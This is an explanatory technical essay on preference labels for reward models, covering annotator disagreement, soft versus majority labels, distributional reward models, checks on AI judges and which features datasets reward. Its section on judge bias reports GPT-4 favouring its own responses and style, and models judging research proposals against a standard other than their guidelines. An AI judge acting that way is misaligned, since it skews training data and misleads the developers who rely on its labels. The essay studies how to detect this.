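| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The responses had 356 and 53 words, and people might reasonably differ over which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error.

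The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the table. The last row covers errors in the responses, such as invented facts, which annotators may have missed or judged less serious. The table has no row for the annotators' own mistakes. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from reading the pairs and did not ask the annotators. Many pairs on which everyone agrees presumably differ in length too, so a difference in length may not be why annotators disagreed.

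The number of diverging pairs also doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. If one response were always better and each of four annotators picked the wrong one 16% of the time, half of all pairs would get a split vote. Pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain as near-ties. They make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

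Following the same annotators across many items gives more direct evidence that their standards differ. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators evaluated one another's labels. Stable differences between annotators, and consistent patterns in who agreed with whom, explained the disagreement better than ambiguity in the items did. Mental health experts also disagreed when rating AI responses, which *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes to their different clinical philosophies.

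### Did the annotators have a preference?

Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about people who give different answers to the same question. As Zaller and Feldman (1992) recount, the political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many respondents have no meaningful attitude on an issue and politely pick an answer almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference, by contrast, is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It reflects something the person cares about, but a different wording could produce a different answer.

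Other researchers dispute that unstable answers show missing attitudes. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) attributed nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data to vague questions. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged answers to many questions on the same broad issue and found that much of the apparent instability was measurement error in single questions.

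In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both explanations as the main cause. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer to an identical two-way question, often within minutes. Improving the wording barely helped. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions, even when they have real preferences. Someone who gives their preferred answer 87% of the time would change their answer about 23% of the time. Asking such a person several times would reveal which answer they prefer.

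Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply Converse's question to preference data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view.

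These counts depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, but a slip with the rating slider would look the same. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

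Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these prompts equivalent, but 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings for these two prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording affected the whole group and not just a few erratic individuals.

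### What a consistency filter removes

To measure inconsistency across the whole of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings}}$$

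The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators had average ratios below 1.

The detailed results support smaller effects from filtering out inconsistent annotators than the abstract states. According to the abstract, filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.19 points higher than the other half, so keeping only that half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

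To produce majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly sampled five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Sampling only from the consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and sampling only from the inconsistent half flipped 11 (7%). These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. They don't report how many labels would flip with a random half of the annotators, so some of the 17 could be due to chance.

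A high ratio may also reflect good judgment. Li and colleagues wrote prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so one theme can contain both mild and severe requests. An annotator might rate five self-harm prompts 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity. The variance is 770, and if random sets of this person's ratings have the same variance, the ratio is 1. Another annotator who gives all five prompts 90 because of their topic would have a ratio of 0. The filter would remove the first annotator and keep the second, even though only the first distinguished mild requests from severe ones.

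Annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so the filter mostly removes permissive views. Part of this pattern could be noise, because random ratings average about 50 and would pull down an annotator's mean if careful ratings are usually higher. But permissive annotators may also judge requests case by case, and the ratio doesn't show which explanation is right.

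The filter doesn't clearly target a demographic group. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings, but annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted the ratio.

Repeating identical items is a better test of consistency, because differences in severity can't affect the result. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, or 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

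### Training on a 3–2 vote

Even without knowing why annotators disagreed, a developer must decide how to present the vote to the reward model. For the egg question, let Δ be the short answer's score minus the long answer's score. A majority label records only that the short answer won. Five separate labels enter the pair five times, three times with the short answer as the chosen response and twice with the long one. A soft label enters it once, with a 60% preference for the short answer:

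$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The table shows how hard each method pushes the gap up (positive) or down (negative).

| Current gap Δ | Predicted preference for the short answer | Majority label | Five separate labels | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.41 | 60% | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 80% | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

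Training on the majority label always widens the gap, as a unanimous vote would. Training on five separate labels or one soft label stops at a gap of 0.41, where the predicted preference matches the vote. These two methods differ only in weight, because the five labels together count five times as much as the soft label.

Majority labels also exaggerate small preferences across a dataset. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer in each pair, the majority of a random panel of five will favour it in about 68% of pairs. Using one label per pair, each from a different random person, would give the correct 60% on average.

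A soft label still doesn't show why annotators disagreed. A 3–2 vote gives a label of 60% whether the two in the minority made a mistake, the two wanted an explanation, or all five guessed. Five votes also give only a rough estimate, since five people guessing at random would split 3–2 one way or the other 62.5% of the time.

### Predicting the spread

Separate labels didn't help reward models recognise disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on either combined or separate labels, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. In MultiPref, switching to separate labels made the model less confident whether or not people disagreed. Its average predicted preference fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

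A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings also remained confident on pairs where annotators' preferences diverged. The average gap between the rewards it gave the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, 1.34 when they had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.

When a reward model gives each response a single score, it is hard to tell indifference from disagreement. Equal scores can mean that all the annotators are indifferent, or that half strongly prefer one response and half the other. A distributional reward model instead predicts a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues tested one that predicts a mean and a variance. It treats score differences within 0.5 of zero as ties, differences from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences.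 Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted share of each category matches the annotators' answers.

Suppose the mean difference between two responses is 1. The model predicts that almost nobody prefers the lower-scoring response if the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, but that 23% of people do if it is 2.

Another version predicts how likely an annotator is to give a response each rating from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely.

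The table compares these models. Detection is the probability that a model ranks a pair on which annotators strongly disagree as more divisive than a pair on which they agree. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
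| Bradley-Terry, separate labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model improved detection of divided pairs without losing accuracy. But even the best detector ranks a divided pair below an agreed one about a third of the time, so it is more useful for choosing pairs to review than for deleting them automatically. Zhang and colleagues used it this way on WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of the 50 prompts the model ranked most divisive, 21 involved disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were ambiguous.

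### One label or several

The main argument for majority labels is that a single product usually has to behave in one way. If 60% of users prefer short answers, always giving short answers satisfies 60% of users. Giving short answers 60% of the time and long ones 40% satisfies only 52%, because users often get the length they don't want. For a question with one correct answer, the majority is also usually more reliable than any single annotator.

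Soft labels alone wouldn't produce a model that serves both groups. With DPO and a β of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the short answer by about 58 at the training optimum. If the two answers started out equally likely, the short one would end up at 98% and the other at 2%. To serve the minority, the developer needs another measure, such as training the model to ask what the user wants or offering a length setting.

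The spread helps in deciding when to do this, and it can also show that the losing response was acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support.

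That percentage is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. Still, the study shows that people often accept several answers to the same prompt, which a forced choice can't record.

Developers can keep individual labels in a dataset and still train on the majority label. If they store only the majority, they can't recover the individual votes later. A developer could use those votes to find pairs where annotators disagreed about a refusal, write a policy on when to refuse, and relabel the pairs to match.

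## Checking labels made by AI judges

Collecting several human votes on every pair is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model label the pairs instead. An AI judge can apply the same instructions to hundreds of thousands of pairs, but it can also repeat the same mistake on thousands of them. Labeling each pair several times and counting disagreements won't reveal the mistake if the judge gives the same wrong label every time.

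### How a judge produces a label

The developer writes a prompt containing the user's request, the responses and the criteria. The judge then either scores each response or picks the better of two. As with human annotators, scores often tie, while choosing between pairs takes more judgments when there are many responses. The judge's choice can also depend on which response comes first.

Many prompts have the judge give its reasons before its verdict. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so the reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. For the egg question, a judge that first lists what each answer leaves out may notice that the longer one doesn't specify when to start timing.

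A developer can also read a soft label from the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge must answer "A" or "B", and it gives "A" a probability of 0.63 and "B" 0.27, with the rest going to other words. The preference for A is:

$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})} = \frac{0.63}{0.63+0.27} = 0.70$$

If a judge gives response A a 70% probability of being better, the share of people who prefer A may be different. The developer can check this by grouping pairs with similar probabilities and counting how often people chose the response the judge favoured. The probabilities are less informative when the judge writes out its reasons first, because after writing a paragraph in favour of A, it will give "A" a probability near 1 even if the decision was close. Sampling several separate sets of reasons and averaging the verdicts gives a better estimate of the judge's uncertainty.

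### How UltraFeedback's scores became pairs

For each prompt in UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues chose four models at random from a pool of 17. They gave GPT-4 a written description of every score from 1 to 5 and showed it all four responses together so that it would apply the same standard to each.

GPT-4 also wrote a separate critique of each response, seeing only that response, and gave it an overall score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averages of the four scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same human-labelled datasets to the training data for both. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the model trained on averages predicted people's choices 65.2% of the time, and the model trained on overall scores 62.0%. On three other datasets the two were within about a point of each other. The advantage on WebGPT could come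 from scoring qualities separately or from showing GPT-4 the responses side by side.

Four responses per prompt make six possible pairs, so the 63,967 prompts could have produced 383,802 pairs. The dataset has 340,025, and tied averages probably account for most of the difference. Each average combines four whole-number ratings, so a one-point difference on one quality shifts it by 0.25, which can be enough to decide a label. Training treats such a pair the same as one in which the chosen response scored three points higher on every quality.

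Another weakness is that GPT-4 was one of the 17 models, so it sometimes scored its own responses. If the models were sampled at random, about 12% of pairs (2 in 17) would contain a GPT-4 response.

### Swapping the order

The cheapest check needs no human labels. The developer shows the judge each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and counts reversals, meaning pairs for which the preferred response changes. Suppose 400 pairs give these results:

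| The judge chose | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same response both times | 300 |
| Whichever response came first | 80 |
| Whichever response came second | 20 |

The reversal rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%. A judge that chose at random would reverse its choice on half the pairs, but it would pick the first position both times about as often as it picked the second both times. Here the judge picked the first position both times on 80 pairs and the second both times on 20, so it favours the first position.

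Averaging the probabilities from both orders cancels much of this bias. If the judge gives the short egg answer 0.70 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, the soft label is 0.60. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) averaged over both orders when testing whether models could judge research proposals. Swapping the order changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging, so frequent reversals may indicate a weak judge as well as a biased one.

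Randomising the order requires only one judgement per pair. Cui and colleagues did this when GPT-4 compared their trained model with others. It stops the bias from favouring one model overall, but each verdict still depends partly on position. This matters more for training data, where the model learns from every label, than for a benchmark average. When a judge scores four responses together, there are 24 possible orders, and the developer can test a few of them on a sample.

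### Comparing a sample with human labels

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so the next step is to compare its labels with human ones. People label a random sample of the dataset without seeing the judge's answers. If they agree on a share *a* of *n* pairs, the 95% margin of error is about:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If agreement is 78% on a sample of 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so agreement on the whole dataset is probably between 74% and 82%. Halving the margin requires four times as many pairs. If the sample is split equally among four subjects, each has only 100 pairs and a margin of about 8 points.

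Whether 78% is good depends on how often people agree with each other. Let *e_h* be the chance that a person picks the worse response and *e_j* the chance that the judge does. If they make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-e_h)(1-e_j) + e_h e_j \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e_j = \frac{1-e_h-a}{1-2e_h}$$

In the earlier example, two people agreed 73% of the time and each was wrong on about 16% of pairs. Even a perfect judge would match either person only 84% of the time. A judge that matches them 78% of the time would be wrong on about 9% of pairs, fewer than either person, but sampling error alone means the judge's true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 15%. Comparing the judge with the majority vote of three people gives a clearer answer, because a perfect judge would match that majority 93% of the time.

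As with agreement between people, these estimates are too favourable if people and the judge make the same mistakes.

Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random answers would agree about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the safer conclusion is that GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with each other, not more often. Only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the rest came from three benchmarks for comparing models, so the result is mostly about GPT-4 as a judge in general.

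On those three benchmarks, Cui and colleagues also compared how often each judge preferred their trained model to a rival. The table covers the 266 pairs on which at least two students agreed. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was a second AI judge.

| Benchmark | Students | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 78.5% | 83.9% | 95.1% |
| Evol-Instruct | 68.1% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| UltraChat | 46.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
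| Average | 64.3% | 67.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-4's average win rate differed from the students' by only 3 points, but it was 11 points lower on one benchmark and almost 15 points higher on another. For reasoning tasks, an expert worked out which answers were correct. The students' verdicts closely matched the expert's, whereas GPT-4 gave the trained model too many losses and too few ties.

### Repeating the judge's vote

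Running the judge again on the same pairs shows how much its labels depend on chance. If two runs agree on 98% of pairs, randomness has little effect on the labels, but many of them could still be wrong. Some developers turn off random sampling, which makes a rerun uninformative because it gives almost exactly the same answers.

Repeated votes from one AI judge remove less error than votes from different people. People differ in knowledge, taste and attention, so one person may notice what another missed. Every run of a judge uses the same model and criteria, so whatever caused an error in one run will probably cause it again in another.

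Suppose a single vote is wrong on 16% of pairs. The table compares voters who make independent mistakes with a judge that is always wrong on the same 12% of pairs and makes occasional random mistakes on the rest.

| Votes per pair | Error with independent mistakes | Error with mostly repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 12.1% |

However many times the second judge votes, its error can't fall below 12%.

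Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. On all three benchmarks in the students' test, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet differed from the students in the same direction, although different companies built them. The test had about 90 pairs per benchmark, so this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat two AI judges as two independent votes.

### Testing for the judge's own style and for length

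AI judges make some repeated mistakes because they favor certain kinds of text. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favor its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. This bias could affect more of UltraFeedback than the 12% of pairs with a GPT-4 response, because other responses came from models such as Vicuna, which was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

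A judge that often picks its own responses isn't necessarily biased, since they may be better. The test is whether it picks them more often than people do on the same pairs:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own response}) - P(\text{people pick that response})$$

If GPT-4 picked its own response in 75% of such pairs and people picked GPT-4's response in 65%, the excess would be 10 percentage points. The same calculation works for length, using how often the judge and people pick the longer response. It measures only how much more the judge favours length than people do, so it can't detect a preference that both share.

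Developers can test an AI judge for bias by editing the responses and having it label them again. To test for length bias, they can pad one response by repeating its points. If the verdict moves towards the padded response, the judge is rewarding length, because the padding added nothing useful. To test whether the judge favours its own style, they can take pairs in which it wrote one response and have a different model reword both without changing their content. If the judge's own responses win less often after rewording, it was probably favouring their style. Rewording can introduce errors, so people should check a sample of the edits.

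A benchmark can hide a judge's self-preference if that judge helped create it. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of the difficult chat items in RewardBench. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels could therefore score well on those items by learning GPT-4's preferences.

### People and small models on the same 720 items

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), a paper from the CoMeDi workshop on annotator disagreement, presents a controlled comparison of human and model labels. It uses 720 items from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with a conversation and two possible responses. Thirty-three computer science students rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two responses directly. Two students labelled each item in both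 ways, following deliberately general instructions.

| Agreement between students | Rating single responses | Comparing two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference, counting ties | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither ratings nor direct choices were clearly more reliable, and the two often differed for the same student. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, little better than the match between two different students. The two methods also produced strong disagreement on different items, with an overlap of only about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

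Dsouza and Kovatchev then used language models to label the items. They first measured perplexity and counted the more predictable response as preferred, then prompted the models to rate or compare the responses. Most pairs of models agreed on the perplexity labels with a kappa above 0.8, and the lowest kappa was 0.75. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that this agreement makes automatic labels more reliable for training, though less diverse.

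That conclusion is too favorable. Three of the five pairings compared a model with its own instruction-tuned version. The other two compared models from different companies, but these were probably trained on much the same kind of text and so would assign high probability to similar sentences, whether or not those sentences were good answers.

Prompting a model for labels is closer to how developers use AI judges, but the prompted labels matched people poorly. Labels from three models with 3.5 to 8 billion parameters correlated with the students' average scores at only 0.2 to 0.25, and labels from a model with 1 billion parameters showed no correlation. Disagreement between the students explains some of this, but not most of it. The kappa between two students was 0.43, so a judge that perfectly predicted the average student's score would still have a correlation of almost 0.8 with the average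 of two students' scores.

All the models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, so these correlations don't describe a strong current judge. The models also didn't disagree on the same items as the students, and their ratings of how hard each item was to judge didn't help predict the students' disagreement.

### What reward models learn from AI labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had models revise and compare responses according to a list of written principles. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested a more direct approach, replacing human labels with an AI judge's to train the reward model, as part of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People liked the resulting model's summaries about as much as those from a model trained on human labels. This result helped make AI labels a standard option, but the judge and the trained models are now old.

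*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists noise rates from several papers of that period. The listed rates for the judge in the RLAIF study are 22% on summaries and about 28–30% on HH-RLHF conversations. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, they are 15–34% for AI judges and 19–37% for people. These figures shouldn't be read as rates of wrong labels. The AI judges' rates come from disagreement with human labels, so a judge that corrected a human mistake would have a higher noise rate.

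Cui and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three datasets of human preferences. Comparing the two gives evidence about what human labels add. The table shows the share of human choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Test set | UltraFeedback only | With human-labelled datasets | Did the added data include this source? |
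|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

Adding human labels helped the reward model only on the sources those labels came from. The model may have learned more about those prompts and annotators without getting better at predicting other people's preferences.

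More recent results with human labels are stronger. Reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder alternative to RewardBench, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, both about 10 points above the previous best for a reward model. But the improvement can't be attributed to human labelling alone, because HelpSteer3-Preference also has different prompts and responses from the datasets used to train earlier reward models, and some of those datasets contain human labels too. A cleaner test would be to train the same reward model on the same pairs, changing only the source of the labels.

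### When judging takes expertise

For some texts, even experts can't check a label against a known answer. Baig and colleagues studied one such kind of text, proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, and four researchers scored each question's proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

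The first scores would have made poor labels, because a preference taken from one researcher's scores matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% after the discussions, counting only judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The standard for the final 92 pairs was stricter. A researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and score them at least two points apart.

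To estimate how well experts would do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who supplied the label. They randomly drew one such score for each proposal and treated the proposal with the higher score as the preferred one. This preference matched the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

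The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst matched them on 41%. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so Fable 5 was barely above chance and the ranking of the models means little.

Baig and colleagues had kept only pairs with a clear winner, so close calls can't explain these scores. One cause was that the models often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question that prompted it. They had received the same guidelines as the researchers, which included an instruction not to focus on that. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

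Giving Fable 5 the researchers' guidelines raised its score from 46% to 60%. Examples of earlier judgments helped some models but made Claude Opus 5 worse. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, instead of learning to recognise a good proposal.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly short answers without searching the web. More time might change both the researchers' labels and the models' answers. The labels also record only which proposal the researchers preferred, because nobody carried out the research to see which worked better.

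A model's performance on other tasks is a poor guide to how well it judges proposals. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance when judging proposals. A developer therefore needs to test a judge on the kind of text it will label.

### Dividing the work between people and models

AI labels are cheap, and their criteria are explicit. If a developer changes the policy on refusals, a judge can relabel the whole dataset under the new instructions, whereas human annotators would need retraining and months of work. A judge's labels also don't vary with fatigue. This consistency is useful when the criteria are right and the judge follows them, but the research proposals show that a judge can be given clear guidelines and still apply a different standard.

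Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, 86.0% on RewardBench, limits the quality of any dataset it labels. The argument holds for GPT-4's repeated mistakes, which a reward model can learn as if they were preferences. Random mistakes matter less, since a reward model trained on many pairs can become more accurate than the individual labels. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models. This suggests the companies found specialist labels worth paying for, but it doesn't show for which tasks. OpenAI's terms can also restrict commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 labelled.

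Labeling by specialists can be extremely slow. Based on the schedule for the research proposals, the ten researchers spent about 90 hours in total on scoring and discussion and produced 92 usable pairs, or roughly one per hour of expert time.

It therefore makes sense to send people only the pairs on which their judgment is most likely to improve the label. Reversals are one way to find these pairs. Suppose the judge reverses on 25% of pairs and its labels there are no better than guesses, while 5% of its labels on the other pairs are wrong. Using the judge's labels for every pair gives an overall error of about 16%. If three people vote on each reversed pair and their majority is wrong 7% of the time, the overall error falls to 5.5%, and people label only a quarter of the pairs. The reversed pairs are probably harder than average, though. If the majority is wrong on 25% of them, the overall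 error is 10%.

Miranda and colleagues tried to learn which pairs people should label. Using pairs that had both human and AI labels, they trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on different mixtures of the two. Reward models trained on the mixture with the best predicted performance did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The method needs a substantial set of pairs with both kinds of label before it can save any work.

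A routing rule based on the judge's uncertainty will miss the pairs that the judge labels confidently but wrongly. People should therefore also label a random sample of the pairs that the judge would handle alone. If they often disagree with the judge on one kind of prompt, such as questions about medication, the developer can send all prompts of that kind to specialists, even when the judge's answers are consistent.

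## Finding out which features the labels reward

Annotators and AI judges can agree perfectly because they share a habit, such as always choosing the longer response. Kappa can't detect this habit because it is calculated from the labels alone. To find out what the labels reward, a developer has to check which features the chosen responses have more often than the rejected ones.

### Testing features one already suspects

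The simplest test starts with a short list of features, such as length, formatting and a friendly tone. The developer measures how much the two responses in each pair differ on each feature, then fits a logistic regression to predict the label:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha + b_L\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + b_F\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + b_T\,\Delta_{\text{tone}}\big)$$

Each *b* is the effect of one feature on the log-odds of winning when the other features stay the same, and α measures any preference for the first position. A program can count words and bullet points, but a person or a model has to rate tone.

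It is important to include the features together because they overlap. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, one response has a bulleted list and the other doesn't:

| | Pairs | Wins for the response with a list |
|---|---|---|
| The list response is longer | 800 | 520 (65%) |
| The list response is shorter | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

Lists seem to help more than they do, because the response with a list is usually longer and longer responses tend to win. The response with a list wins 60% of the time, which is a log-odds effect of 0.41 if length is ignored. To separate the two effects, let *b_F* be the effect of having a list and *b_L* the effect of being longer. The log-odds that the list response wins are *b_F* + *b_L* = 0.62 when it is longer and *b_F* − *b_L* = −0.41 when it is shorter. This gives 0.51 for length and only 0.11 for the list, so between two responses of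 equal length, the one with a list would win about 53% of the time.

Holding length fixed can also hide a real effect. If annotators like lists partly because lists leave room for more detail, some of that preference will show up as a preference for length. The regression can't account for anything the developer didn't measure, such as completeness, which may be why longer responses win.

Whether a rewarded feature is a problem depends on the standard the labels were meant to follow. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators were supposed to prefer the better-formatted response when two were equally correct and followed instructions equally well, and the shorter one if they tied on everything else. A preference for neat formatting in that dataset would therefore partly reflect the guidelines, while a preference for longer responses just because they are longer would go against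 them.

### Finding features nobody listed

A regression of this kind tests only the features that the developer thought of. The method in *What's in My Human Feedback?* finds features in the responses themselves. Movva and colleagues use three steps:

1. They convert both responses into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder then summarises the difference. This is a small neural network that turns its input into a list of features, most of them zero, and whose training rewards it for rebuilding the input from that list. Theirs has 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in any pair, so each feature tends to capture one recurring kind of difference. A positive value means the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does.
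2. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the label, holding the difference in word count fixed.

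The first two steps don't use the labels. They show what the dataset can measure, meaning the ways its paired responses differ. Only the third step shows which preferences the labels express.

In both the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, annotators were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Annotators with identical values could therefore have produced labels about different things in the two datasets. Analyzing how responses differ requires no labels, so a developer can do it before paying for any.

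The descriptions are approximate. Their average correlation with the feature values was 0.33 across all features, and about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed the significance test. Movva and colleagues advise reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a description.

### What the labels in seven datasets reward

The table shows some of the largest or most surprising effects. Each effect is a response's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than the other response, minus its predicted win rate when it has less. An effect of +19 points means the response with more of the feature is predicted to win about 59.5% of the time, and −31 means about 34.5%.

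| Dataset | Feature | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engaging with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting | −14 |
| PRISM | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasising environmental sustainability | −34 |
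| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfilling a harmful request | −34 |
| TuluDPO | Fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines | +10 |

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so these effects describe more open-ended conversations.

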